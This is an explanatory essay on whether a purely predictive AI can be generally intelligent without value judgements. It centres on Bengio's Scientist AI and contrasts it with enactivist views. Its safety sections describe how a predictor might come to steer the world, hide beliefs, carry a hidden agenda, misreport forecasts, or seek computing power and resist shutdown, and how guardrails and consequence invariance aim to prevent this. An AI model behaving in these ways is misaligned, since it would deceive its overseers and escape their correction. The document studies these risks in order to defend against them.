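# Whether a purely predictive system can be generally intelligent without built-in value judgements

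## Prediction, general intelligence and five kinds of value judgement

A predictive system takes in data and gives out probabilities, such as the probability that it will rain tomorrow, that a patient has diabetes, or that the next word of a sentence is "the". Some researchers and philosophers think that a machine built only to estimate what is true or likely could become generally intelligent, able to answer questions and solve problems across the range that people do, without caring about anything. Others think that nothing can make sense of the world unless it also judges what matters, what is good or what is worth knowing. The dispute matters in practice because some AI researchers hope to build powerful systems that only predict.

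A predictor is a system that outputs probability estimates and is trained only to make them accurate, such as a program that learns from weather records to estimate the chance of rain. An agent is a system that selects its outputs or actions because of the outcomes they bring about, such as a chess program that picks moves because they lead to checkmate.

### How a predictor learns

Training needs a measure of how bad a forecast was. A common choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3. The loss is −ln 0.3 (about 1.20) if it rains and −ln 0.7 (about 0.36) if it stays dry. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, notes that some theorists of the brain call the same quantity "surprise".

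If thirty of a hundred days with the same morning sky turn out wet, a forecast of 0.3 every morning gives an average log loss of 0.61 per day, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.1. The training algorithm finds the forecast with the lowest loss by small steps. Each wet day pushes the estimate p up with a strength of 1/p, and each dry day pushes it down with a strength of 1/(1 − p). The pushes cancel when 30/p = 70/(1 − p), which happens at p = 0.3, the true frequency. (Log loss is one of several proper scoring rules, under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score.) The procedure doesn't refer to anything that rain affects, such as harvests, floods or the need for an umbrella.

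Language models learn in the same way, but they predict the next piece of text instead of the weather. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reported that the best text-compression programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, where a bit is the log loss on a fair coin toss. People needed only about 1 bit because they could use general knowledge and the logic of the passage. A program would have to capture some of that knowledge to match them. Legg and Hutter also noted the concern that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general-purpose intelligence.

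### Facts, values and an umbrella

The idea that one could estimate the facts and leave the value judgements to somebody else is old. David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals start with statements about what is the case and then move, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. He could not see how the "ought" followed from the "is". Later philosophers generalised this into a distinction between facts, which observation and reasoning can settle, and values, which concern what is good, bad, beautiful or obligatory. Max Weber applied the distinction to scholarship in the lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917), arguing that science can establish facts and logical relations but that how one should act is a different sort of problem.

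Not everyone accepts the gap between "is" and "ought". Arthur Prior pointed out that from "He is a sea captain" it seems to follow that he ought to do what a sea captain ought to do. But any duty this inference gives him is already part of the idea of a captain's office, so the dispute becomes whether "sea captain" is a purely factual description.

Where the distinction holds, it suggests a clean division of labour in which a forecaster supplies probabilities and the people using the forecast supply the values. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3. Ana rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting wet at 5. If she leaves the umbrella at home, her expected nuisance is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so she should carry it. Ben also rates carrying at 1 but getting wet at only 2. His expected nuisance without the umbrella is 0.6, so he should leave it at home.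 In general, a person should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds the nuisance of carrying it divided by the nuisance of getting wet, which puts Ana's threshold at 0.2 and Ben's at 0.5. Both use the same forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know their preferences or have any opinion about getting wet.

Critics of the pure predictor can accept this arithmetic and still point to decisions made before the predictor produced the 0.3. Someone decided that rain, rather than pollen, was worth forecasting, that past mornings were a guide to this one, and that log loss was the right penalty. Whether those decisions count as value judgements depends on what the term means.

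### Five kinds of value judgement

It covers at least five things.

- Epistemic standards are standards for good belief or theory, such as accuracy, simplicity or calibration (a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance). An astronomer who prefers the simpler of two orbits that fit the same sightings applies one.
- Judgements of which errors or features matter rank some mistakes as worse than others, or pick out some aspects of the world for attention. A flood service that would rather raise ten false alarms than miss one flood has made such a judgement.
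- Preferences over outcomes rank states of the world. Ana would rather be dry than wet.
- A stake of one's own belongs to a system for which things can go well or badly by its own lights, as survival does for an organism. A bacterium that fails to find sugar starves.
- Moral and other evaluative commitments are convictions about what is right, just, beautiful or admirable. Someone who thinks it wrong to withhold a flood warning from a poor district holds one.

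A system can have one of these five kinds of value judgement without having another. A chess program ranks outcomes, since it selects moves that lead to winning positions, but there is little reason to think that anything goes badly for the program when it loses. A bacterium may have a stake in what happens to it, but it surely has no morality. An argument that intelligence needs one of the five therefore doesn't show that it needs any of the other four, and much of the dispute comes from people who establish one and then write as if they had established another.

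The need for epistemic standards is the easiest to show. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and ask for the next number. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it yields 58 for k = 5. Both continuations fit the four numbers, so choosing between them requires a further standard, such as the preference for simpler rules known as Occam's razor. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar lesson from a mathematical result called the No Free Lunch theorem, which is that learning from data requires assumptions about it. So any predictor that copes with new cases embodies some epistemic standard. If that is all a critic means by a value judgement, the critic is right, but the point is a minor one because preferring 10 to 58 does not commit anyone to a view about floods.

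### Predicting values and holding them

A value can also enter a predictive system in three ways. Consider a system that predicts which patients will refuse a blood transfusion. The hospital's engineers chose that question because they wanted to plan operations safely, so their values shaped the system. To predict well, the system also has to represent patients' values, such as the belief among Jehovah's Witnesses that transfusion is forbidden. Neither fact shows that a value guides the system itself, which would be the third way. The system may use the prohibition as it uses blood pressure, as another input to its forecast.

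Any system that understands the world broadly must represent values, because people act on them. Chollet lists an expectation of goal-directed behaviour among the assumptions that are probably innate to human thought. Someone who watches one shape follow another may infer that the first is chasing and the second is fleeing, without sharing either aim.

The role that outcomes play in selecting a system's output is a better clue to whether a value guides the system than the labels in its code. Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, observes that to a computer an increase in a variable named "reward" is no different from an increase in one named "punishment", since both names are human labels. Similarly, engineers may adjust a program until its "loss" is low, but this does not show that the program wants a low loss. The point about names is limited, though, because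 a variable could steer what a system does whatever anyone calls it.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3 but announces 0.6 so that Ben will take his umbrella and stay dry. The forecaster has become an agent, because a preference about Ben now guides the forecast. If the true chance is 0.3, the expected log loss is 0.79 for announcing 0.6 and 0.61 for announcing 0.3. Training on log loss therefore discourages this kind of misreporting, at least for events like the weather that the forecast cannot influence.

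### What counts as general intelligence

The answer also depends on the meaning of "generally intelligent", and some definitions decide the matter in advance. The best-known one comes from Legg and Hutter, who looked through psychologists' accounts of intelligence and found in many of them a notion of success, which implies some goal to succeed at. They concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version places an agent π in every environment μ that a computer could simulate. Each environment pays out rewards that add up to at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the total that the agent can expect there. The agent's intelligence is the weighted sum

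Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for most.

Legg and Hutter allowed that something might be intelligent without any objective, but said its intelligence would be "unobservable" and, more importantly, of no practical consequence. This is hard to accept for a predictor, whose forecasts anyone can check and use. Their own survey includes a test in which the subject continues letter sequences (such as a, d, g, j) graded by complexity. They class it as a test for passive environments and object that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". That may be true, but it leaves open how much the spectator understands.

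The goals in this definition can also be minimal. One of Legg and Hutter's illustrations is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins money for a correct guess. The rules of the game supply the goal, and the player only has to predict. Other definitions require more. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, collected several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in terms of goals and found that they imply an underlying agency in whatever meets them. One, from Roli and colleagues in 2022, requires a truly general AI to identify and refine its own goals without human intervention. A pure predictor fails that definition by stipulation, so the failure gives no information about what a predictor can do.

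Gamez, by contrast, treats prediction as the most important component of intelligence. Suppose two agents work out how to move a heavy rock fifty metres, but only one is strong enough to do it. A measure based on goals or rewards gives the stronger agent a higher intelligence score, even though both understood the problem equally well. Gamez's alternative compares an agent's predictions with its later sensor readings and internal states, and adjusts for complexity. In *P*, Gamez (2025) reports testing a measure based on the same hypothesis on an agent in a virtual maze and another that forecasts time series.

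This separates understanding from wanting and from the physical ability to act, but it too settles the dispute by definition, this time in the predictor's favour. Chen objects that predictive definitions do not adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit, and proposes adding the ability to gain from them. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, treats predicting raw signals as necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Gamez concedes that a system could score highly on his measure by filling itself with counters that rise by one at every step and predicting them all perfectly. To rule this out, the person measuring has to decide which states count. This is a judgement about which features matter, but the system itself need not make it.

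Chollet's definition is closer to neutral. He equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Roughly, a system's score on a task rises with the skill it reaches and with how far the test situations differ from its training, and falls with the built-in knowledge and experience it needed. The formula weights each task by its importance, which is a value judgement, but the evaluator sets the weights. Chollet assumes that the system produces skilled programs and explicitly chooses not to model why it should pursue that goal.

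A fair test of the predictor should keep this neutrality by measuring performance across many kinds of question and problem, including new ones that nobody prepared the system for. The range should be roughly that of humans because, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against Legg and Hutter, no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities that include knowledge, mathematics, memory and reasoning about novel problems. None of the ten requires the system to have its own goals. Even in the planning tasks, which require a sequence of actions towards a specific goal, the examiner can name the goal, and a predictor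 could attempt the tasks by estimating how likely each candidate plan is to reach it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise lists this kind of cognitive equivalence and "autonomous goal-pursuit" as separate definitions.

The predictor could fail such a test. Anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on valuing should expect a system without values to fail part of it, most likely the unfamiliar problems.

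### Four positions

Defenders of the pure predictor, including the researchers who proposed a system called Scientist AI, hold that a machine could understand the world in depth without preferring any outcome to another. Enactive cognitive scientists, who study mind as an activity of living things, reply that a situation has meaning only for a being with something at stake in it. Some philosophers of language and ethics argue that many ordinary descriptions, perhaps including "intelligent" itself, already contain evaluations, so nobody can master these descriptions from a wholly neutral standpoint. Others maintain that an agent's beliefs and values are so entangled that no one could remove the values without changing the beliefs.

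## The case that a predictor can understand the world and prefer nothing

Defenders of the pure predictor can start from Solomonoff induction, an idealized mathematical method for predicting any sequence of symbols from its beginning. Ray Solomonoff published the method in 1964, and nothing in it ranks one future as better than another.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Fix a general-purpose computer and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s. The weight of a data sequence x is then

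M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. To find the probability that the symbol b comes next, one divides M(xb) by M(x). Programs that have got a symbol wrong drop out, and the weights of the rest determine the forecast.

The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 shows the effect. Suppose the shortest program for counting in twos is 20 bits long, and the shortest program for the polynomial that continues with 58 is 50 bits. If these were the only candidates, 10 would be 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable as 58.

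If a program of ℓ bits generates the data, that program never drops out of the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−ℓ), however long x grows. The predictor's total log loss on x is −log₂ M(x) bits, so it never exceeds ℓ. For a program of 1,000 bits, the average loss over the first million symbols is at most 0.001 bits per symbol. A similar bound holds when the data are partly random: the predictor loses only a fixed number of bits more than a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. These bounds apply to anything a computer could simulate, which may well include people.

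The only standard in the formula is the one that favours short programs. This is an epistemic standard, and it has no bearing on whether rain is welcome. (The lengths do depend somewhat on which computer one fixes at the start.)

No real machine can carry out Solomonoff's method, since no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever print a given string. The method also considers every hypothesis, while a finite predictor has to choose which ones to consider. So Solomonoff's result shows that prediction with unlimited computation needs no preferences over outcomes, but a critic may still suspect that prediction with limited computation does.

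### AIXI adds the reward

Marcus Hutter, the co-author of the goal-based definition of intelligence, turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent in 2000 and named it AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose the action, it compares plans. In simplified form,

value of a plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (r₁ + … + r_m),

where the sum runs over all programs q that fit the history so far, and r₁ to r_m are the rewards that q would give if the agent followed the plan. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan and then repeats the calculation.

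The first factor is the weight from Solomonoff's method of prediction, and the rewards enter only in the second. Telling the system to minimise the total reward instead of maximising it would reverse its choices but leave every weight unchanged. The same understanding of the world would serve opposite aims, which suggests that prediction and value are separate modules.

Prediction and preference are less separate in practice than in theory. An agent's actions affect which data it sees, so an agent that seeks reward will learn different things from one that avoids it. A formula that cleanly separates the two also doesn't prove that a brain or a neural network could. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) concedes that we can't disentangle desires from understanding in humans, and so proposes that machines should depart from the human template.

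### Intelligence without the other two pillars of agency

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build the Scientist AI, a practical system related to Solomonoff's predictor. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the system to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple to the ground whether the person under the tree is good or bad, and a good simulator of those laws would forecast outcomes without preferring any of them. The comparison shows that prediction without preference is possible, though a physics simulator answers a far narrower range of questions than a general intelligence would have to.

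The same paper divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred outcome. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. The paper holds that training on log likelihood introduces no such preference. Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and reasoning.

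*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system should be much less dangerous if it lacks any one of intelligence, goals or affordances (ways to act on the world). For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but cannot act. The paper's proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals. It would also have few affordances, since its predictor can only output probabilities. The design restricts both goals and affordances in case either restriction fails.

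### Contextualization

A predictor of this kind has to learn most of what it knows from text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as to persuade, joke, boast or lie. A language model trained to continue this text learns these purposes along with the facts, and its data doesn't distinguish true sentences from popular ones.

LawZero's remedy is contextualization, in which software rewrites the training data so that every statement in it is true. A sentence goes in as a fact if a direct measurement, a completed computation or a mathematical proof supports it. Anything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said it at a particular time. For example, the false sentence "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement that Ptolemy claimed this. Greetings, expressions of taste and moral statements also become communication acts.

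If people flooded the internet with posts saying that the Earth is flat, each post would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the claim. In contextualized data, each post is evidence about the people who wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal account of the design, uses a real example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. The record would state that in 2025 the FAQ said the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², and would leave open whether this is true.

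When someone makes a claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true, because its truth is one possible reason the person made it. Either a flat Earth or a community with a false belief could explain posts saying that the Earth is flat, but only the second explanation is consistent with the rest of the data. If the community would be just as likely to write these posts on a round planet, then even a million of them don't change the probability that the Earth is flat.

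The distinction between facts and records of speech also lets users ask the finished system either what a person would say about X or whether X is true. With an ordinary language model, they can only ask the first question.

### The Bayesian posterior as the target

Training aims the predictor, which the authors call Q, at a Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from updating a starting distribution (the prior) on the data. If P₀ is the prior and D is the contextualized data, the target for a statement y in a context x is

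P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a predictor that might output 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact depends on others. Shorter models get more weight, much as in Solomonoff's formula. If two theories about a drug end up equally probable, and one gives it a 0.9 chance of working while the other gives it 0.3, the posterior probability that it works is their average, 0.6.

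The prior and the data together determine the posterior, so each well-formed question has exactly one right answer, and a predictor that has reached the posterior cannot choose an answer for its effects. More computing power should bring Q closer to the posterior, but not necessarily to the truth, because a bad prior or patchy data gives a mistaken posterior. When Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest, they mean only that the effects of an answer don't influence which answer it gives.

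### Proposing hypotheses and judging them

An estimator that only gives probabilities cannot come up with a theory or a proof. A second component, called the generator in the overview and the Explainer in the formal paper, does this. To judge whether a conjecture follows from certain axioms, the generator writes a sketch of a proof, and the estimator assigns a probability to each step. The system repeats this with several sketches and averages the results. A good sketch can justify much more confidence than the neural network's quick first guess.

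Only the estimator has to be neutral. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, it does not matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator can evaluate them impartially. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the estimator cannot weigh a hypothesis that the generator never proposes. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare the search for good theories to a visually impaired person's attempt to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Reasoning helps, but only visiting every spot guarantees that no peak is missed. They suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory, so that it at least overlooks none that humans have already proposed.

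The same paper argues that limited computing power would lead even a system without interests to think in terms of molecules or cells. Quantum physics applies to a large molecule in principle, but a machine with limited computing power cannot use it to make accurate predictions. Chemical approximations do better in practice, and for still larger systems, biological concepts do better than chemical ones. This is a good reply to the idea that only creatures with needs would sort the world into useful categories. It is incomplete, though, because someone must decide which range of questions the approximations should be good for, and the paper leaves that to the people who design the training.

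### Consequence invariance

A predictor might still learn to influence the world if training rewarded it for doing so. If engineers kept whichever version made the best forecasts after release, they would favour versions whose forecasts made the world simpler or persuaded people to supply more computing power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems, Bengio gave the extreme example that the world would be much easier to predict if humans killed each other.

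Consequence invariance is the requirement that training never favour a predictor because of what its predictions cause. Engineers must fix the dataset in advance and judge every version by that dataset alone. They may not use reinforcement learning (training by reward) on real-world results or choose between versions based on their performance in deployment. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of releasing its own forecasts. When each of several forecasts would come true if released, the software around the predictor chooses among them by explicit rules.

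Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, based on swapping futures that are equally likely given the past. Imagine a counter that moves one step left or right along a line at each tick, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. Left and right are symmetric under the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them symmetrically. If its forecasts push the counter towards +5 from one side, they must push it equally hard towards −5 from the other, so they cannot steer it to +5 from every starting position. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and that the strength of the protection in general depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they do not analyse.

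The requirement may also be hard to meet, because it forbids letting the results of deployment influence the choice of later predictors. A company would violate it by dropping a design because its released forecasts had disappointed customers.

### The safety bound

Even with an honest target, training might produce a dangerous predictor, either temporarily or as its final result. The formal argument concerns a predictor behind a guardrail, software that compares the chance of a specified harm if an answer is released with the chance if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to something the designers have marked as harmful, so the guardrail withholds it.

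Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, by the lights of the ideal posterior, deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem is that, at any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, among all the predictors that random initialisation could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share at any level. At each level, the initial share is at most R, so the share after training is at most C × R. The overall chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is an average of the shares after training, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a billion.

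The substantive claim is therefore that both numbers are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the example given, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot could hurt 100 users only by wrongly approving 100 critical replies to each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The argument for a small C relies on consequence invariance: training contains no signal that points towards the harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

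The calculation for the chatbot is much less reassuring than it looks, because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. One blind spot about slow emotional manipulation could produce all 10,000 errors at once, and if one predictor in a thousand had that blind spot, R would be at least 0.001. The paper says that its theorem does not assume independence and that its figure is only illustrative. It also says that dangerous predictors could be far less rare if harmful errors lay in directions that the training loss barely penalises. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Experimenters could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

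The argument also requires the prior and the dataset to be neutral. The ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, since many small acceptable risks can add up. The bound covers only one kind of failure, in which the predictor works towards harm of its own accord. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, hostile queries, agents that someone builds on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors.

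### Predicting agents without being one

A system that understood the world would have to predict people who plan, bargain and deceive. After Bengio's talk, an audience member asked whether a system that can do this is already capable of agency. The predictor treats Bezos's or a burglar's next move as a fact to estimate, but the estimate contains everything needed to make the move.

If the system can predict which company Jeff Bezos would buy next, or which window a burglar would try, somebody could use the prediction as advice.

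Bengio accepted the point about capability but said the difference depends on what the user asks. An answer about what a person would say or do next resembles that person's own action, as it does in a base model (a language model trained only to predict text), but an answer about whether something is true doesn't correspond to anyone's action. When answering the second kind of question, the system treats the burglar's wish for jewellery as another input to the forecast, like the patients' beliefs about transfusion.

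The predictor is therefore still not an agent. If it gives the burglary a probability of 0.2, it does so because of the evidence, whether or not the figure helps the burglar. The distinction between predicting and acting is sound, but it protects people only as long as they keep the two separate. 80,000 Hours suggested to Bengio that someone could ask the predictor which action would most probably achieve a goal and then carry out that action. Bengio agreed, and he intends to build agents in roughly this way, but with the predictor also asked about harm. The combined system would have a goal that its users had openly supplied.

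### Whether goals could arise in training

Training adjusts Q to fit a fixed set of past data, and no action in the world could improve that fit. This is the reply to the objection that accuracy is itself a goal, and that a capable system pursuing it would have reason to acquire computing power and resist being switched off, as it would with almost any other goal. A system that valued its future accuracy would be different, and consequence invariance is meant to avoid rewarding such a system.

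This removes a reason for goals to arise but does not show that they can't arise by chance. Bengio again answers that they would be rare. In the board game Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good at each turn, so a player who moved at random would have a chance of about 0.01^100, or 10^−200, of making 100 good moves in a row. Pursuing a difficult goal against opposition takes a similar run of well-chosen outputs. The argument works well against pure chance but less well against training, which routinely produces such runs. It leaves open whether some of the machinery that makes predictions accurate could also serve a goal.

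A hidden agenda might instead enter through the theories. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer. Ten extra bits divide the theory's prior probability by 2^10 = 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. The agenda would also use computing power that the system needs for prediction, so the theory would fit the data less well.

But the extra length might be small. A model that predicts people well already contains detailed descriptions of planners and schemers, so having one of them choose an answer may take few additional bits. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a related worry about Solomonoff induction in 2016. Some short programs might simulate whole worlds, with intelligent inhabitants who work out that someone is using their world to make predictions and try to influence the results. Some programs that the formula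 includes could then have a utility even though the formula itself has none. The 2025 paper grants that this kind of threat needs more research.

### Beliefs that stay hidden

A network's output might also differ from what it represents internally. Because the training data mostly show what people say, the network may learn to output what a person would say even where its internal representation is more accurate. Researchers call the problem of finding out what the network represents "eliciting latent knowledge".

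Contextualization addresses part of this, because it gives questions about truth their own form. The Explainer must also state its reasons in ordinary language, and the estimator's probabilities for those reasons affect the answer. An explanation that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion should therefore raise the loss. Bengio claims that, as a result, a system with enough data and computing power might fail to report something it could have deduced, but would not confidently assert a falsehood. This may be enough for a guardrail, since the operators can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

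Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs that no statement in the system's language expresses. Bengio also said in the talk that he could not completely rule out a drift in meaning, in which a sentence such as "this action is safe" comes to mean something else inside the network. The formal paper proposes checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether the system rejects contradictions. These tests would be less likely to catch drift that is consistent across all of them.

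Hidden beliefs matter more for safety than for whether understanding requires values. A predictor that knew things about bridges but did not state them would be harder to trust, but that hidden knowledge would not by itself make the predictor care whether a bridge fell.

### Whether it would work in practice

The formal results on accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. It also assumes that the system will learn to use the factual form correctly in subjects such as psychology and history, where almost all the data are communication acts. The argument is that a single fact can explain many reports. If a compound lowers blood pressure, that explains what doctors, patients and drug companies say about it, whereas a model that had only the reports would need a separate explanation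 for each. This is plausible for blood pressure but less so for the causes of the First World War, where the reports disagree and no measurement settles the matter.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that only answers questions would not know less than an ordinary language model, because contextualization adds information and removes none. One could recover next-word prediction from the Scientist AI by asking, for each possible next word, how probable it is that the speaker's sentence continued with that word. The format therefore loses nothing in principle, but this does not show that training would be equally efficient, and Bengio and colleagues say they have not verified this empirically.

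Critics also point out that data without experiments often cannot show what causes what. Ice-cream sales and drownings rise together, and a passive observer has to work out that hot weather causes both. The predictor's data would include the results of other people's experiments, which would help. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it could learn from records of what any agent did and what followed. But it would still depend on someone else having done the right experiment.

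Bengio expects the Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as current models of the same size, since it would use the same kinds of network and optimisation methods. Fine-tuning an existing model would be cheaper and might make it more honest, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to a model trained from scratch. The March 2026 overview described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

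### What the designers concede, and which values remain

Fornasiere and colleagues do not recommend their machine as a model for human scientists. They write that human science is "rightly situated, shaped by the questions and interests that impact human life", and regard this partiality as a condition of responsibility. They want a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure AI can handle the same responsibility.

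They also concede that the system would not seek experiments. If two theories fitted all past observations equally well, it would average over both and have no drive to find out which was right. The 2025 paper did plan a separate component to propose informative experiments, which humans would then carry out or simulate. The lack of drive is a large concession to critics who think that curiosity is part of intelligence. Defenders can accept it easily, because a system can understand what the evidence supports without wanting more of it.

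The design excludes three of the five kinds of value judgement from the predictor. The predictor has no preferences over outcomes, because nothing in its training favours one future over another. It has no stake in what happens, because nothing it does helps it continue to exist and no state of the world is a loss for it. It has no moral commitments, although it can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle. LawZero describes it as neither sycophantic nor scheming, but also not saintly.

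A predictor still needs epistemic standards. It has to be calibrated and consistent, and its prior has to favour short explanations. These are the only value judgements that the argument from Solomonoff induction shows to be necessary.

Judgements of which errors or features matter are harder to locate. Designers decide what counts as harm, how much risk is acceptable and which sources are reliable enough to supply facts. The formal paper also requires that training give substantial weight to questions about harm. This weighting does not change the right answer to any question, but a machine with limited computing power will be most accurate on the questions its training concentrated on. The generator has to select a few relevant hypotheses from an unlimited supply, and it can do this by whether they improve the estimates, without reference to what anyone wants. A finite predictor therefore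 needs some way to allocate its computing power, and in the Scientist AI this comes partly from the standard of accuracy and partly from its designers.

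## The case that making sense of the world requires something at stake

A finite predictor cannot consider everything it has learned each time someone asks it a question, so it has to find the few relevant facts and ignore the rest. Enactive cognitive scientists and some philosophers think that only a being with something to lose can do this.

### A robot, a battery and a bomb

The relevance problem is how to find which of indefinitely many facts bear on the situation at hand without checking them all. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces it, under the name "frame problem", with a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 works out that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon brings the bomb along.

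The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to work out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

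R2D1 fails because it has to check every fact before it can ignore the irrelevant ones. Dennett says that people know trillions of things, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. A machine that checked a million facts a second would need more than eleven days to check a trillion. Yet a person who wants a midnight snack just goes to the fridge and makes a sandwich, and would drop the plan at once if told that the turkey was poisoned.

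The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already attacked AI on related grounds in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The AI programs of the time stored knowledge as explicit statements and applied rules to them. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus thought this was the wrong starting point. According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), he traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. A mind that starts with a store of neutral facts needs rules for picking out which facts matter now, and then more rules for applying those rules. On Dreyfus's view, a skilled person never starts from neutral facts. A cook who sees smoke coming from a pan takes it off the heat because he already sees the situation as one that requires it.

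Dennett agreed that many of Dreyfus's complaints related to the frame problem, but called it "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI". Anyone who believes that a physical brain does the thinking has to explain how it finds the relevant facts. Saying that the smoke simply looks urgent describes this ability without explaining it. Dennett compared philosophers who stop at such a description to someone who explains how a magician saws a lady in half by saying that he only makes it look that way.

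### From self-maintenance to a point of view

Enactive cognitive science tries to supply the missing explanation. The name comes from a 1991 book by Francisco Varela and colleagues. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the approach treats perception and action as one continuous exchange with the surroundings. It rejects the idea that perception first builds an internal map of the world, which the mind then consults to act.

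Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese's *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) describes how this exchange could give rise to relevance. It starts with the fact that a living cell produces itself. The cell's enzymes help build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Every process in this network enables at least one other and depends on at least one other.

A cell is precarious. If its processes stop, its parts decay and it falls apart, whereas a stone can remain a stone without doing anything.

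Precariousness alone accounts only for the difference between being alive and being dead. For some living states to be better or worse than others, a cell must also regulate its own viability, which means responding to harmful trends before they kill it. Suppose a cell dies when its store of sugar falls below 10 units. If it has 14 units and is losing one a minute, it will reach that limit in four minutes, but if it is gaining one a minute, it is in no danger. A cell that regulates its viability acts differently in the two cases, even though its store is the same.

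Such a cell has a point of view, in the sense that things are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. Enactivists call this way of relating to its surroundings "sense-making".

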